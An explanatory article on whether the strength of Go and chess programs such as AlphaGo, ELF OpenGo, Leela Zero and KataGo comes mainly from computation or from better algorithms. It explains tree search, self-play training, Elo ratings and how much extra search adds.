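# Compute and algorithms in the strength of trained game-playing AI systems

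## How do these programs choose moves, and how is their strength measured?

Computer programs play chess, Go, shogi and many other board games better than any human. The strongest combine a trained evaluator, which judges positions, with a search, which uses the evaluator to look ahead from the current position. IBM's Deep Blue beat the human world chess champion in 1997. The best Go players remained stronger than programs until DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built AlphaGo, which it followed in 2017 with AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. Most strong Go programs since then follow AlphaZero's design, including Facebook's ELF OpenGo, the volunteer project Leela Zero, and KataGo, an open-source program by David Wu that volunteers are still training in 2026.

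One explanation for the strength of these programs is that it comes mostly from computation. On this view, programs of similar design end up about equally strong once trained, and the remaining gaps reflect how much computing was used to train them and to choose each move. A competing explanation attributes more of the strength to better algorithms. Testing either explanation requires some knowledge of what the programs compute and what a rating measures.

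### Choosing one move

An AlphaZero-style program has a single neural network with two outputs. The policy output, p, assigns a probability to every possible move, of which there are 362 on a full-size Go board, including passing. The value output, v, is a number that estimates the result of the game, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) write this as (p, v) = f(s), where s is the position, in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. AlphaGo Zero merged the separate policy and value networks that earlier versions of AlphaGo used (DeepMind, 2017).

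A program could simply play the move with the highest policy probability. Go programmers call this playing with the raw network, and it already makes for a strong player. Search makes it much stronger. Wu explains the reason in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*: the program tries out the plausible moves and checks whether the network misjudged them at first sight. The method is Monte Carlo tree search, a name left over from older programs that finished games with random moves. AlphaZero-style programs use the network's value estimate instead. One move goes like this:

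1. The program runs the network on the current position, the root of the tree, and stores the policy probabilities of the legal moves.
2. It walks down the tree. At each position it takes the move with the highest selection score, which combines the move's average value so far with a bonus for moves that have a high policy probability and few visits.
3. When the walk reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the program adds it and runs the network on it once.
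4. The new value estimate travels back up the path. Every position on the way gains one visit and folds the estimate into its average, from the point of view of the player to move.
5. The program repeats the walk until its budget runs out, then plays the root move with the most visits.

Each walk through the search tree is called a visit or a playout, though programs count the two slightly differently. A walk usually requires one network evaluation. AlphaZero made 800 walks per move during training.

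The selection score does most of the work. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives KataGo's version as

score = V + 1.1 × P × √(total visits to all moves) / (1 + N)

where V is the move's average value, P its policy probability and N its own visits. Suppose that after 100 visits move A has a probability of 0.5, 80 visits and an average value of 0.10, while move B has a probability of 0.2, 8 visits and an average of 0.05. A scores 0.10 + 0.07 = 0.17. B scores 0.05 + 0.24 = 0.29, so the next visit goes to B although B looks worse. If about ten more visits leave B's average where it was, the bonus shrinks and the search returns to A. If they turn up something good, B's average rises and the visits keep flowing to it. The policy decides where the search looks first, and the values decide where it stays.

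### The self-play loop

Nobody has to supply the network with expert games. AlphaZero's training started from random weights and the rules, and ran in a loop. The current network plays both sides of a game, with a full tree search at every move. For each position the program records the share of visits that each move received, π, and when the game ends it records the result, z. Training then adjusts the network's weights to reduce

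loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises value estimates that differ from the actual result. The second penalises a policy that differs from the distribution of visits, and the third keeps the weights θ small. The improved network then plays the next games.

The loop works because the network plays better with search than without it. The search's visit counts therefore reflect stronger play than the network's own, and training on them teaches the network to produce in one evaluation what previously took hundreds. Search with the improved network is stronger again. Random noise added to the root probabilities makes the search try some moves the network rates as unlikely. Without it, the loop could keep missing the same good moves.

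AlphaZero continually updates a single network during training. In AlphaGo Zero, each new version had to win 55% of its games against the best earlier one before it could generate self-play games. Wu kept a similar test for KataGo, requiring a candidate to win at least 100 of 200 games. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero's training used 44 million self-play games for chess, 24 million for shogi and 21 million for Go.

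### Alpha-beta search

For decades chess engines used alpha-beta search instead, and Stockfish, the best known of them, still does. Alpha-beta search examines moves to increasing depth, on the assumption that each side will choose its best reply, and skips lines that cannot change the decision. If one move guarantees equality and the first reply to another move wins a rook for the opponent, the search can skip the remaining replies to that second move. The method depends on examining good moves early and on a fast evaluator. In 2017 Stockfish scored positions with handcrafted features (it has since moved to a small neural network) and examined 70 million positions a second, compared with AlphaZero's 80,000. According to Silver and colleagues, alpha-beta search also passes the evaluation of the single best line up to the root, including any large error in it, while Monte Carlo tree search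 averages over many evaluations, so errors tend to cancel.

### Two budgets of computation, four kinds of progress

Training compute is all the computation used to produce a system's fixed weights, including the self-play games. Inference compute is what the finished system uses to choose moves during play. AlphaZero used 5,000 of Google's TPU chips for self-play and 64 later-generation TPUs to train its networks, but the finished program played its matches on a single machine with four TPUs. The program also searches for moves during self-play, so a more efficient search reduces both training and inference compute.

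Algorithmic progress is any change that raises strength with the amount of computation held fixed. KataGo's history includes changes of this kind to its architecture, training method, search and code. In the architecture, or structure of the network, Wu added layers that pool information from the whole board at once, whereas AlphaZero's network passed it from neighbour to neighbour. In training, KataGo's network also learns to predict who will own each point at the end of the game, so the training signal indicates where on the board it misjudged the position. In March 2022, KataGo's developers replaced the search tree with a graph. The release that preceded the project's switch to transformer networks in August 2026 contained code optimisations that make the same networks run faster. These categories overlap, because a new architecture often needs new code before it runs at a competitive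 speed.

### What an Elo rating says

Players of games have no natural unit of strength, only results against one another. The Elo system, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised for human chess, turns results into numbers. If A has rating R_A and B has rating R_B, A's expected score is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where a win counts 1 and a draw ½. Only the difference enters the formula.

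| Rating lead | Calculation | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)) = 1 / 1.562 | 64% |
| 200 | 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.5)) = 1 / 1.316 | 76% |
| 400 | 1 / (1 + 10^(−1)) = 1 / 1.1 | 91% |

Each 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. (The AlphaZero preprint prints the formula with e in place of 10, which would make a 400-point lead worth only 73%; base ten is the standard.)

The formula can also be inverted, so that a score E gives a rating gap of 400 × log₁₀(E / (1 − E)). In 2019 Wu matched KataGo against ELF OpenGo for 400 games, and KataGo won 239, or 59.75%, which corresponds to a lead of 69 points. The margin of error at two standard deviations was ±36 points, so even after 400 games the true lead could plausibly have been 35 points or 100.

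Elo ratings are relative. Adding 1,000 points to every player's rating changes no prediction, so a rating of 3,000 on one list need not mean the same as 3,000 on another. Jones (2021) found a rare way around this in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*. He studied the connection game Hex on boards small enough for an existing program to play perfectly, and set the rating of perfect play to zero. Go and chess have no such reference point. Draws also make ratings harder to compare between games, because they pull expected scores towards one half. Silver and colleagues note that the frequent draws in top-level chess compress its Elo scale compared with Go or shogi, so 100 points in chess and 100 points in Go don't represent the same amount of progress.

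The Elo scale also assumes transitivity, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. Rock-paper-scissors breaks this rule. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) shows that Elo can misrank players even when their order is transitive, because the formula also needs the gaps between players to add up. If A leads B by 200 points and B leads C by 200, Elo predicts a 91% score for A against C. If the true figure is 80%, no set of ratings fits all three pairings.

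Ratings depend on the pool of opponents. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) proved in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* that when the transitivity assumption fails, there are always at least two schedules of play that lead to different final ratings for the same players. For example, suppose A scores 76% against B, B scores 76% against C, and C scores 76% against A. If the organiser schedules only A–B and B–C games, A settles 400 points above C. With only B–C and C–A games, B settles 400 points above A, even though A scores 76% against B. If all three pairings are equally common, all three players get the same rating.

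*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) cites evidence of such failures among real Go programs, and adds that near-copies of one player in the pool can distort the predictions for every player. This is a concern for anyone who rates successive snapshots of a single training run against each other. KataGo's public training site rates its networks only against other KataGo networks. It mixes different ones to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects, but still warns that the ratings might be mildly inflated.

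### Equal visits and equal time

A match between two networks also needs a rule about how much computation each side may use, which can be either the same number of visits or the same time on the same hardware. The choice can reverse the result, because a visit takes more computation with a large network than with a small one. Wu estimates that the computation for one evaluation is proportional to the number of blocks (groups of layers) times the square of the number of channels (the width of each layer). KataGo's 2019 training run began with 6 blocks of 96 channels and ended with 20 blocks of 256. By that measure, a visit at the end of the run took about 24 times as much computation as a visit at the start.

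A large network might lead a small one by 100 Elo at equal visits but take twice as long per evaluation. With equal time, the small network gets twice the visits. According to KataGo's site, doubling the speed is worth around 150 to 250 Elo, which would turn the small network's 100-point deficit into a lead of 50 to 150. Both results are correct, because the equal-visits match compares how well the networks judge positions per evaluation, while the equal-time match compares how strongly they play on that machine.

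The site plots its main ratings at equal visits because volunteers' hardware varies too widely for any other measure, and it states that this favours larger and slower networks. Wu noted the same bias in his own 2019 comparison, where ratings at equal search nodes favoured Leela Zero's final network, which had 40 blocks to ELF's 20. A larger network can still keep its lead when both networks have equal time. When KataGo's "b28" network appeared in May 2024, community tests suggested that it beat the smaller "b18" series at equal total time as well as at equal visits.

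Equal time also has weaknesses. It rewards good engineering as well as good networks. In Wu's matches, letting ELF evaluate 32 positions at once instead of 16 cut the time for 16,000 playouts from 9 seconds to 7.5, with no change to the network. Equal time also means little when the programs run on different hardware. In 2017 AlphaZero and Stockfish each had one minute per move, and AlphaZero lost none of the 100 games, but it ran on four TPUs and Stockfish ran on 64 processor threads, and there is no agreed way to equate the two.

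### Turning Elo into computation

Comparing an algorithmic improvement with extra computing requires expressing both in the same unit. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed the compute-equivalent gain for this purpose, with language models in mind, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. If a system trained with compute C has the improvement, and an unimproved system would need an estimated compute C′ to perform as well, the gain is C′/C.

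For games the calculation is short. If each doubling of computation adds a fixed number of Elo points, then

compute-equivalent gain = 2^(Elo gain / Elo per doubling)

If each doubling of compute adds 150 Elo, an improvement of 300 Elo is equivalent to two doublings, or a factor of 4. If each doubling adds 250 Elo, the same improvement is equivalent to a factor of only 2.3. The factor is therefore very sensitive to the Elo gained per doubling, which experimenters have to measure. It also matters whether they double training compute or inference compute, because the two may not add strength at the same rate.

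The formula assumes that the rate is constant, but evidence from outside games suggests that the size of a gain can depend on scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared small language models built on the transformer, today's dominant architecture, with models built on the older LSTM. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a more demanding one. They also found that gains do not simply multiply. The individual improvements they tested implied a combined factor of 21.7, but the measured factor was 7.9. A single compute-equivalent gain for "the transformer" or for "better training" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scale and the baseline.

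Forecasters of AI progress care about these measurements because they make the same calculation on a larger scale. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts growth in training compute at about 4.5-fold a year and in algorithmic efficiency at about threefold, so "effective" compute grows more than tenfold a year. If money, chips or power run short, only growth in algorithmic efficiency is left. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that forecasters usually infer this growth as a residual, the part of progress that compute doesn't explain. Residuals are imprecise. For example, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates 3.5-fold a year, with a confidence interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold. In board games, an experimenter can measure an algorithm's effect directly by fixing the computation, changing the algorithm and playing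 a few hundred games.

### Two propositions

The claim that computation accounts for the strength of trained game-playing systems combines two claims, and evidence for one does not necessarily support the other.

The first claim is that programs with similar designs, each trained until further training adds little, reach about the same strength when they get the same computation per move. If independent projects using AlphaZero's method finished hundreds of Elo apart under those conditions, that would be evidence against the claim.

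The second proposition is that compute explains the gaps that remain. If this is true, we should be able to predict the rating difference between two programs from how much training and inference compute each used and how much Elo each doubling of compute adds. A new architecture, training method, search or piece of code that adds a lot of strength with the same compute would be evidence against it.

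Either proposition could be true without the other. For instance, all programs of one design might converge, and a better architecture might then improve every program that adopts it without any extra computation. The first proposition also depends on what counts as "similar". A defender can attribute any gap that doesn't fit to a difference in design, but the more differences count as design, the more of the credit goes to algorithms rather than computation.

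## Do separately trained Go programs end up at similar strength?

DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero's method in October 2017 without releasing the code or the trained networks, and within a year several groups had built their own programs from the description. These projects are a good test of whether similar designs end up about equally strong, because they had different teams, hardware and budgets. In mid-2019 the leading open programs looked close in strength. A year later KataGo had gained more than 700 Elo, and its networks are still improving in 2026.

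### The AlphaGo versions

DeepMind's own programs come first, because a single team rated them all under the same rules. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), ran an internal tournament with five seconds per move:

| Program | Hardware | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (beat Fan Hui, 2015) | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol, 2016) | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
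| AlphaGo Master (beat professionals 60–0 online, 2017) | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero after 40 days of training | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Zero's raw network scored 3,055, close to AlphaGo Fan with its full search.

AlphaGo Zero is rated 1,446 Elo points above AlphaGo Lee and runs on four chips instead of 48. A smaller version of AlphaGo Zero, after only three days of training, had already beaten AlphaGo Lee 100–0 under the two-hour time controls of the Lee Sedol match. The two programs differ in design, however. AlphaGo Lee learned first from human games, used separate policy and value networks, and played out fast random games as part of its evaluation. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, credit the change of algorithm for the gain in power and efficiency, but they also mention better hardware, so software doesn't explain the whole drop in chips. The gap is evidence that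 algorithms matter, but because the designs differ, it doesn't test whether separately trained programs end up at similar strength.

AlphaGo Master is a better test. It came from the same laboratory as AlphaGo Zero and used essentially the same algorithm and architecture and the same four TPUs, but it also had human games and handcrafted input features. AlphaGo Zero led it by 327 Elo points in the tournament. AlphaGo Zero also won a separate 100-game match, with two hours per side, by 89–11, which implies a lead of about 360. The difference could come from the human data or from the size and length of AlphaGo Zero's final training run, which used a 40-block network and 29 million games.

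A third pair was much closer in strength. In the AlphaZero preprint, Silver and colleagues played AlphaZero against the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero, and AlphaZero won 60 games to 40. That corresponds to a lead of 70 Elo, with a margin of error of about the same size at two standard deviations. The two programs were trained separately, using slightly different procedures and 20-block networks, so the result fits the convergence claim, although it does not show that either program had stopped improving.

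### ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero

Leela Zero, which Gian-Carlo Pascutto launched in October 2017, relied on volunteers' graphics cards. Facebook's researchers trained ELF OpenGo on 2,000 GPUs. Tian and Zitnick (2018) first announced in *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo* that ELF had beaten Leela Zero 200–0. They corrected the post a day later because a flaw in their set-up had given Leela Zero less time than intended. They replayed the series with 50 seconds per move for both sides, and ELF won 198–2. ELF won a longer series at the same time limit 980–18 (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019, *ELF OpenGo*), which puts it about 700 Elo ahead.

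Leela Zero and ELF were built from the same published method, but ELF was 700 Elo stronger in the spring of 2018. Leela Zero was still in training, and it closed that gap within about a year. Its network from 25 April had 15 blocks of 192 channels, compared with ELF's 20 blocks of 224, and its volunteers went on to train networks of 40 blocks. By 2019, the last several Leela Zero networks that Wu tested were much stronger than even ELF's improved final version at 1,600 visits per move. Fixing the number of visits favours Leela Zero's larger networks, and Leela Zero had also trained on games generated with ELF's networks.

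Facebook's team also repeated its own experiment. The version of ELF that beat Leela Zero was a prototype, trained with code that the team changed along the way. The team later trained a new network of almost the same size from scratch, on similar hardware. Tian and colleagues put the new network about 150 Elo above the prototype, which would mean winning 70% of games, whereas Facebook (2019) gave a win rate of 60%, or 70 Elo. Either difference is small next to the 700 Elo that separated ELF from Leela Zero, so the team's two training runs reached similar strength.

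### KataGo reaches the same level, then leaves it

KataGo's first serious run lasted a week in February 2019 and stopped at about the level of Leela Zero's 130th network. The second ran for 19 days in May and June on at most 28 GPUs. The resulting program's 400-game match against ELF's final network was one of three that Wu ran, all of the same length and with both programs on a single GPU:

| Limit per move | KataGo's wins | KataGo's lead in Elo |
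|---|---|---|
| 1,600 playouts each | 239 | 69 ± 36 |
| 9 seconds each | 246 | 81 ± 36 |
| 7.5 seconds each, faster ELF settings | 254 | 96 ± 37 |

The margins overlap, so matching the programs by playouts or by time made no clear difference here. Both networks had 20 blocks of 256 channels, so this is one of the fairest comparisons between two independent projects. Wu also rated all three programs in a pool of about 21,000 games at 1,600 visits to place KataGo among Leela Zero's networks. According to KataGo's training history, the June network was roughly as strong as Leela Zero's 200th, which has 40 blocks.

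Settings that look minor can outweigh gaps of this size. One forum user ran several games between KataGo and ELF on a weak graphics card at 30 seconds per move. KataGo lost every game when it searched with 16 parallel threads and won every game when it used one. Wu, posting as lightvector, explained in *A new run of KataGo released* that extra threads make a program much weaker per visit, so they help only if they make it much faster. On that card, 16 threads sped up the search by just 16%. The sample is tiny, but the result is a good reason to distrust casual matches between nominally equal programs.

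KataGo's third run, which lasted from December 2019 to June 2020, ended the rough parity. KataGo's developers rated its networks and the 2019 ones together, at 1,200 visits per move:

| Network | Blocks × channels | Days of self-play | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 run, final | 20 × 256 | 19 | 908 |
| 2020 run | 20 × 256 | 15.5 | 959 |
| 2020 run | 20 × 256 | 117 | 1,529 |
| 2020 run, final | 20 × 256 | 157 | 1,645 |
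| 2020 run | 40 × 256 | 117 | 1,687 |
| 2020 run | 40 × 256 | 145.5 | 1,690 |
| 2020 run, final | 40 × 256 | 157 | 1,919 |

The final 40-block network leads the 2019 network by 1,011 points, but it also does about twice as much computation per visit. Between the two 20-block networks the gap is 737 points, which network size can't explain. Better training methods explain some of it, since the new run passed the old run's final level in 12 to 14 days on the same number of GPUs. Most of the gain came over the next four months, when the new run used up to 46 GPUs and larger networks generated many of the games.

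Leela Zero's place on this scale is much less certain. KataGo's developers guess that its 272nd network belongs "very roughly" between 1,250 and 1,450, based on tests with different settings and hardware. If that is right, Leela Zero's later networks were 340 to 540 points above KataGo's 2019 network at equal visits, and KataGo's final 2020 network was about 470 to 670 points above Leela Zero. KataGo's final network and Leela Zero's both have 40 blocks of 256 channels, so two mature programs from the AlphaGo Zero family were around 500 Elo or more apart with networks of the same size and equal visits. The developers warn that ratings from KataGo's pool may not carry over exactly to other programs, but an error of a hundred points either way would still leave a large gap.

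This result is the hardest to reconcile with the convergence claim. A defender could reply that the designs are no longer similar, since KataGo's networks use extra inputs and predict more things than Leela Zero's. A defender could also reply that the two projects may not have trained until further training added little. The second reply is better, because what counts as "further training adds little" turned out to depend on how the project trained.

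### Plateaus that did not last

A Go program's rating can level off before the program reaches its limit, as happened in KataGo's 2020 run. From day 117 to day 145.5, the rating of its 40-block network rose only from 1,687 to 1,690. The developers then lowered the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the weights, and twelve days later the network was rated 1,919. They attribute the large gains to the learning rate, not to the outside data they had also been experimenting with.

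ELF's run also shows, over a longer period, that training can level off well before a network reaches the strength its size allows. Tian and colleagues cut the learning rate twice, by a factor of ten each time, and then took their final network from step 1.29 million of 1.5 million, so the last seventh of the run produced nothing they judged stronger. ELF had more or less levelled off under its own training procedure. Yet KataGo's 20-block networks have the same number of blocks and channels as ELF's, and the best of them in 2020 was 737 points above a KataGo network that already beat ELF.

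Separately trained Go programs seem to have reached similar strength at around the same time, rather than a shared limit. Programs that were close in 2019 later diverged, as the project that continued with better methods and more computation pulled ahead. Strength did level off under each particular combination of network size, learning rate and method of producing games, but it rises again when one of these changes.

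KataGo's public run supports the same conclusion. It began on 28 November 2020 where the 2020 run ended, with volunteers generating the games, and was still going in autumn 2026. By then 1,520 people had contributed more than 106 million training games, compared with 4.2 million in the 2019 run, and the project had uploaded 958 networks. The latest network was also the strongest that KataGo's training site had rated with confidence. It is one of the new transformer networks, which the developers suspect are weaker than they should be because of training problems. In the most recent week on record, about 62 people contributed some 408,000 games.

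The run's overall progress is harder to express as one number. In 2024 KataGo's developers reported that its networks won more than 80% or 90% of games against various benchmark opponents, even when those opponents had much more computing power. They described the results against the best 2020 networks only as favourable. An 80% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 240 Elo and a 90% win rate to about 380, without adjusting for the opponents' extra computing power. The site's Elo graph covers only KataGo networks, so it doesn't show how much of the later rise would carry over to other opponents.

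### Tournaments and the closed programs

The strength of FineArt, from the Chinese internet company Tencent, and Golaxy, from a Chinese research group, is harder to judge because outsiders cannot test them as they can ELF or KataGo, but both play other programs in tournaments. In the final of the World AI Go Tournament in Fuzhou in April 2018, FineArt lost 2–1 to PhoenixGo, another Tencent program, and Leela Zero came third. This order is consistent with Tian and colleagues' remark that PhoenixGo and two other open programs, AQ and MiniGo, played at about Leela Zero's level.

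But a three-game final is weak evidence of which program is stronger. If FineArt had been 200 Elo stronger than PhoenixGo, with a 76% chance of winning each game, it would still have lost a best-of-three match about one time in seven. The Leela Zero network that ELF later beat 198–2 dates from the same week as the Fuzhou tournament, so a program could have finished in the top three there and still been hundreds of Elo points weaker than one that did not take part.

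Longer-running events have a related weakness. The encyclopedia entry *Computer Go UEC Cup* describes a Tokyo tournament, held from 2007 to 2017 and revived in 2019, in which a preliminary round led to a knockout among sixteen programs. A knockout has too few games between any two entrants to measure the gap in their strength. Teams may also use very different machines. In the Life in 19x19 forum discussion *Bot strength*, wineandgolover wrote that FineArt supposedly runs on hundreds of GPUs. If this hearsay is true, FineArt's results reflect its hardware as well as its network.

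Servers where programs play continuously give larger samples. In May 2020 KataGo, running on one GPU, topped the Computer Go Server's 9×9 rankings after more than 100 games against other top programs. Against its strongest few opponents, it won close to half its games, lost one and drew the rest. Many of those opponents had trained specially for 9×9, while KataGo used the same networks for every board size. The draws suggest that the programs were getting near the best possible play on a board this small, where one program has less room to outplay another. Similar results on 9×9 don't imply similar strength on the full-size board.

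The claim that FineArt and Golaxy overtook AlphaGo rests on even weaker evidence. Participants in the forum discussion had no games between either program and AlphaGo. One of them, wineandgolover, recalled that Golaxy's developers were very confident that both programs had overtaken AlphaGo, and wondered how they could know. Wu noticed that Golaxy seemed able to predict scores, as KataGo does, but he knew of no publication describing its methods. It isn't clear how similar the two designs are, so Golaxy isn't evidence for or against convergence.

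### Where AlphaGo would stand is an inference

AlphaGo never played Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, KataGo, FineArt or Golaxy. All claims about its strength relative to these programs, including the common claim that KataGo has long since surpassed it, are therefore inferences of varying quality.

Results against humans set only a lower limit on a program's strength. ELF's prototype won all 20 games against four professionals from the world's top 30, using 50 seconds per move while the humans had unlimited time. AlphaGo Master won 60 out of 60 online. A player with an 86% chance of winning each game, a lead of about 315 Elo, would win 20 in a row about one time in twenty. To have the same chance of winning 60 in a row, a player would need to win about 95% of games, a lead of about 510 Elo. Either program could have been far stronger than that, so their perfect scores against professionals don't show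 which was better.

Tian and colleagues call their 20-block network "arguably comparable" to DeepMind's networks of that size. They base this partly on design, having followed AlphaZero's training details closely. The comparison is a reasonable guess if programs with similar designs reach similar strength, but it can't be evidence that they do, because it depends on that assumption.

Go players have also compared the programs' moves. Uberdude, a strong amateur in the forum discussion, argued that Leela Zero and KataGo were stronger than AlphaGo Lee even with only tens of thousands of playouts per move. Where they chose different moves from AlphaGo Lee in its match against Lee Sedol, he found their continuations convincing. In one position from the second game, Leela Zero and DeepMind's later teaching tool both indicated that AlphaGo Lee had overplayed. This is decent evidence about AlphaGo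 Lee, which DeepMind's later versions beat heavily anyway, but weaker evidence about the 40-day AlphaGo Zero, which matters most for the comparison.

Hardware further complicates the comparison. Another participant estimated that AlphaGo Master ran about a million playouts a minute on DeepMind's machines, while a large KataGo network ran about 100,000 on two consumer graphics cards. That tenfold difference is a little over three doublings. KataGo's site suggests that each doubling adds 150 to 250 Elo, so if that rate still holds for such large searches, the extra playouts could cancel out a lead of several hundred Elo in network strength. Given its gains since 2019, KataGo seems likely to be stronger than AlphaGo on equal hardware, though no match has confirmed this. KataGo on a home computer may well not be stronger than AlphaGo on DeepMind's machines.

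### How independent are these programs?

Separate projects support the convergence claim only to the extent that they are independent. If one copies another's data, their similar strength is weak evidence of what the method would produce on its own.

All the open programs discussed here started from DeepMind's papers. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, describes ELF OpenGo and Leela as reimplementations and PhoenixGo as based on AlphaGo Zero's architecture. Developers then borrowed from one another's programs. KataGo's practice of starting with small networks and enlarging them came from Leela Zero, as did its way of scoring moves that the search has not tried yet. Wu credits SAI, another AlphaGo Zero replication, with a change to the search's starting probabilities. The idea of training a network to predict the opponent's reply came from Darkforest,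 an earlier Facebook program by Yuandong Tian, who later led the work on ELF. Good ideas spread quickly among these developers, which brings their programs closer in strength for reasons unrelated to computation.

Shared data creates a stronger link. Leela Zero used games from ELF's networks, which probably helped it learn faster, so its rise past ELF isn't an independent replication. Facebook later made 20 million self-play games and 1,500 intermediate networks available for anyone to use. KataGo used no outside data in its 2019 run or in the first 117 days of its 2020 run. Its near-parity with ELF in 2019 is therefore the clearest case of convergence in Go. The two programs had different teams and code, shared no games, and used networks of the same size, and they were less than 100 Elo apart. KataGo's 2020 lead over Leela Zero is also fairly clean evidence, but against convergence.

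By 2026 the projects were no longer clearly separate. In March a researcher sponsored by the Chinese company ZhiziGo released a strong network trained mostly on KataGo's public games, using a different optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights). In April KataGo received a larger network from the same source, along with the extra data used to train it, and began generating self-play games with it, so each project was now learning from the other. Developers of closed programs might be doing something similar without disclosing it. wineandgolover mentioned rumours, which he stressed he had not confirmed, that within weeks of a KataGo release at least one closed program had adopted an opening sequence that KataGo favoured.

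Similar strength can also reflect when developers choose to stop training. KataGo's 2019 run ended just after it became slightly stronger than ELF, then one of the strongest public networks. If projects tend to stop soon after passing the best available rival, their programs will end up close to that rival's strength, whether or not the method has a limit there.

The programs also had the same blind spots. Jane Street, the trading firm where Wu worked, described a famously difficult Go problem from a Japanese collection of 1713. Earlier programs failed almost completely on it, and so did KataGo's June 2019 version. Wu then trained KataGo for another week on 28 GPUs, starting most of the games from positions in the problem, after which it handled the problem well. All these programs had failed because they trained on ordinary games that began from an empty board, where positions like this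 one almost never arise, not because of a limit on what the network could learn.

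## How much strength does extra computation during play add?

Faster hardware can make up for a weaker network only if the network gains enough from searching longer. Experimenters measure this gain by keeping the network fixed and changing only the computation per move. In Go, search adds more than 2,000 Elo to a strong raw network, but on the largest machines each further doubling of computation adds much less than the early doublings.

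### One network, with and without search

In DeepMind's 2017 tournament, AlphaGo Zero's network was rated 3,055 Elo on its own and 5,185 with five seconds of search per move. The weights were identical, so the whole 2,130-point difference comes from search. By the Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search, too few for a match to confirm directly. The tournament linked the two versions through opponents of intermediate strength, so the estimate depends on Elo differences adding up across those opponents.

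Silver and colleagues equate 1,600 simulations with about 0.4 seconds of thinking for their smaller, 20-block network. At that speed, it could run 20,000 simulations in five seconds, and the 40-block network used in the tournament could run perhaps 10,000. Going from a single evaluation to 10,000 or 20,000 takes 13 or 14 doublings, so the average gain is roughly 150 to 160 Elo per doubling.

The original AlphaGo gained much less from its last few doublings of hardware. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reports an Elo rating of 2,890 on a single machine with 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs, and 3,140 with the search distributed over 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. The distributed version won 77% of its games against the single-machine version, which implies a slightly smaller lead of 210 Elo. Twenty-two times as many GPUs is about four and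 a half doublings, so each doubling added only about 50 Elo.

### What a doubling of speed is worth

KataGo's training site gives a rule of thumb that each doubling of speed adds 150 to 250 Elo. The rule appears alongside rating games that use "mid to high hundreds of playouts" per move, so it may not hold for much longer searches.

Suppose two players run the same KataGo network with the same time per move, but one has hardware four times as fast. The faster player has two doublings of computation, worth 300 to 500 Elo. Its expected score is between 1 / (1 + 10^(−300/400)) = 85% and 1 / (1 + 10^(−500/400)) = 95%. If each doubling were worth only the 56 Elo implied by AlphaGo's two ratings, the same fourfold advantage would give 112 Elo and an expected score of 66%.

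A side experiment in the 2016 paper supports the higher figures for searches of ordinary size. A Go position can be rotated and mirrored in eight ways without changing its meaning. The team averaged the policy network's output over two, four or eight of these versions, which improved the network's judgement slightly but made each evaluation slower. They then played these variants against AlphaGo's standard policy network, first without search and then inside AlphaGo's full search:

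| Versions averaged | Time per evaluation | Wins without search | Wins with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1 ms | 67% | 55% |
| 2 | 13.9 ms | 67% | 38% |
| 4 | 27.6 ms | 69% | 14% |
| 8 | 55.3 ms | 69% | 5% |

Without search, the slower variants were at least as good as the faster ones. With search, the score fell from 55% to 5% as evaluation time doubled three times, a loss of about 550 Elo, or a little over 180 per doubling. AlphaGo also computed things other than the policy network, so the search as a whole slowed down by less than a factor of eight, and halving its speed may have lost more than 180 Elo.

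### Why returns diminish

Even a constant gain per doubling means steeply diminishing returns per unit of computation. If a doubling is always worth 200 Elo, a program that searches for one second needs one more second to gain 200 Elo, while a program that searches for a minute needs another minute. Returns diminish because search trees branch. If each position has three plausible moves, searching every line one move deeper takes about three times as many visits.

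The gain per doubling also tends to shrink. The 2016 paper includes ratings for AlphaGo on a single machine with 8 GPUs and different numbers of search threads, each of which explores the tree in parallel:

| Search threads | Elo | Gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,203 | |
| 2 | 2,393 | 190 |
| 4 | 2,564 | 171 |
| 8 | 2,665 | 101 |
| 16 | 2,778 | 113 |
| 32 | 2,867 | 89 |

Adding GPUs also brought diminishing returns, and the gains shrank faster. With 40 threads, going from one GPU to two added 557 Elo, going from two to four added 112, and going from four to eight added 40. The first gain was probably so large because one GPU was a bottleneck for 40 threads. The program played slightly worse with 40 threads and one GPU than with one thread and eight GPUs. On the distributed system, going from 176 to 280 GPUs added 28 Elo.

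Part of this decline comes from running the search in parallel. In a search with one thread, each visit can use the results of all earlier visits. Parallel threads start new visits before earlier ones have finished, so less information is available for choosing each move to search. According to KataGo's release notes, using too many threads also forces some to search poor moves because others already occupy the good ones, and the bad results then distort the averages. Doubling the number of processors is therefore worth less than doubling the speed of each one, and AlphaGo's 50 Elo per doubling probably understates the value of doubling its thinking time.

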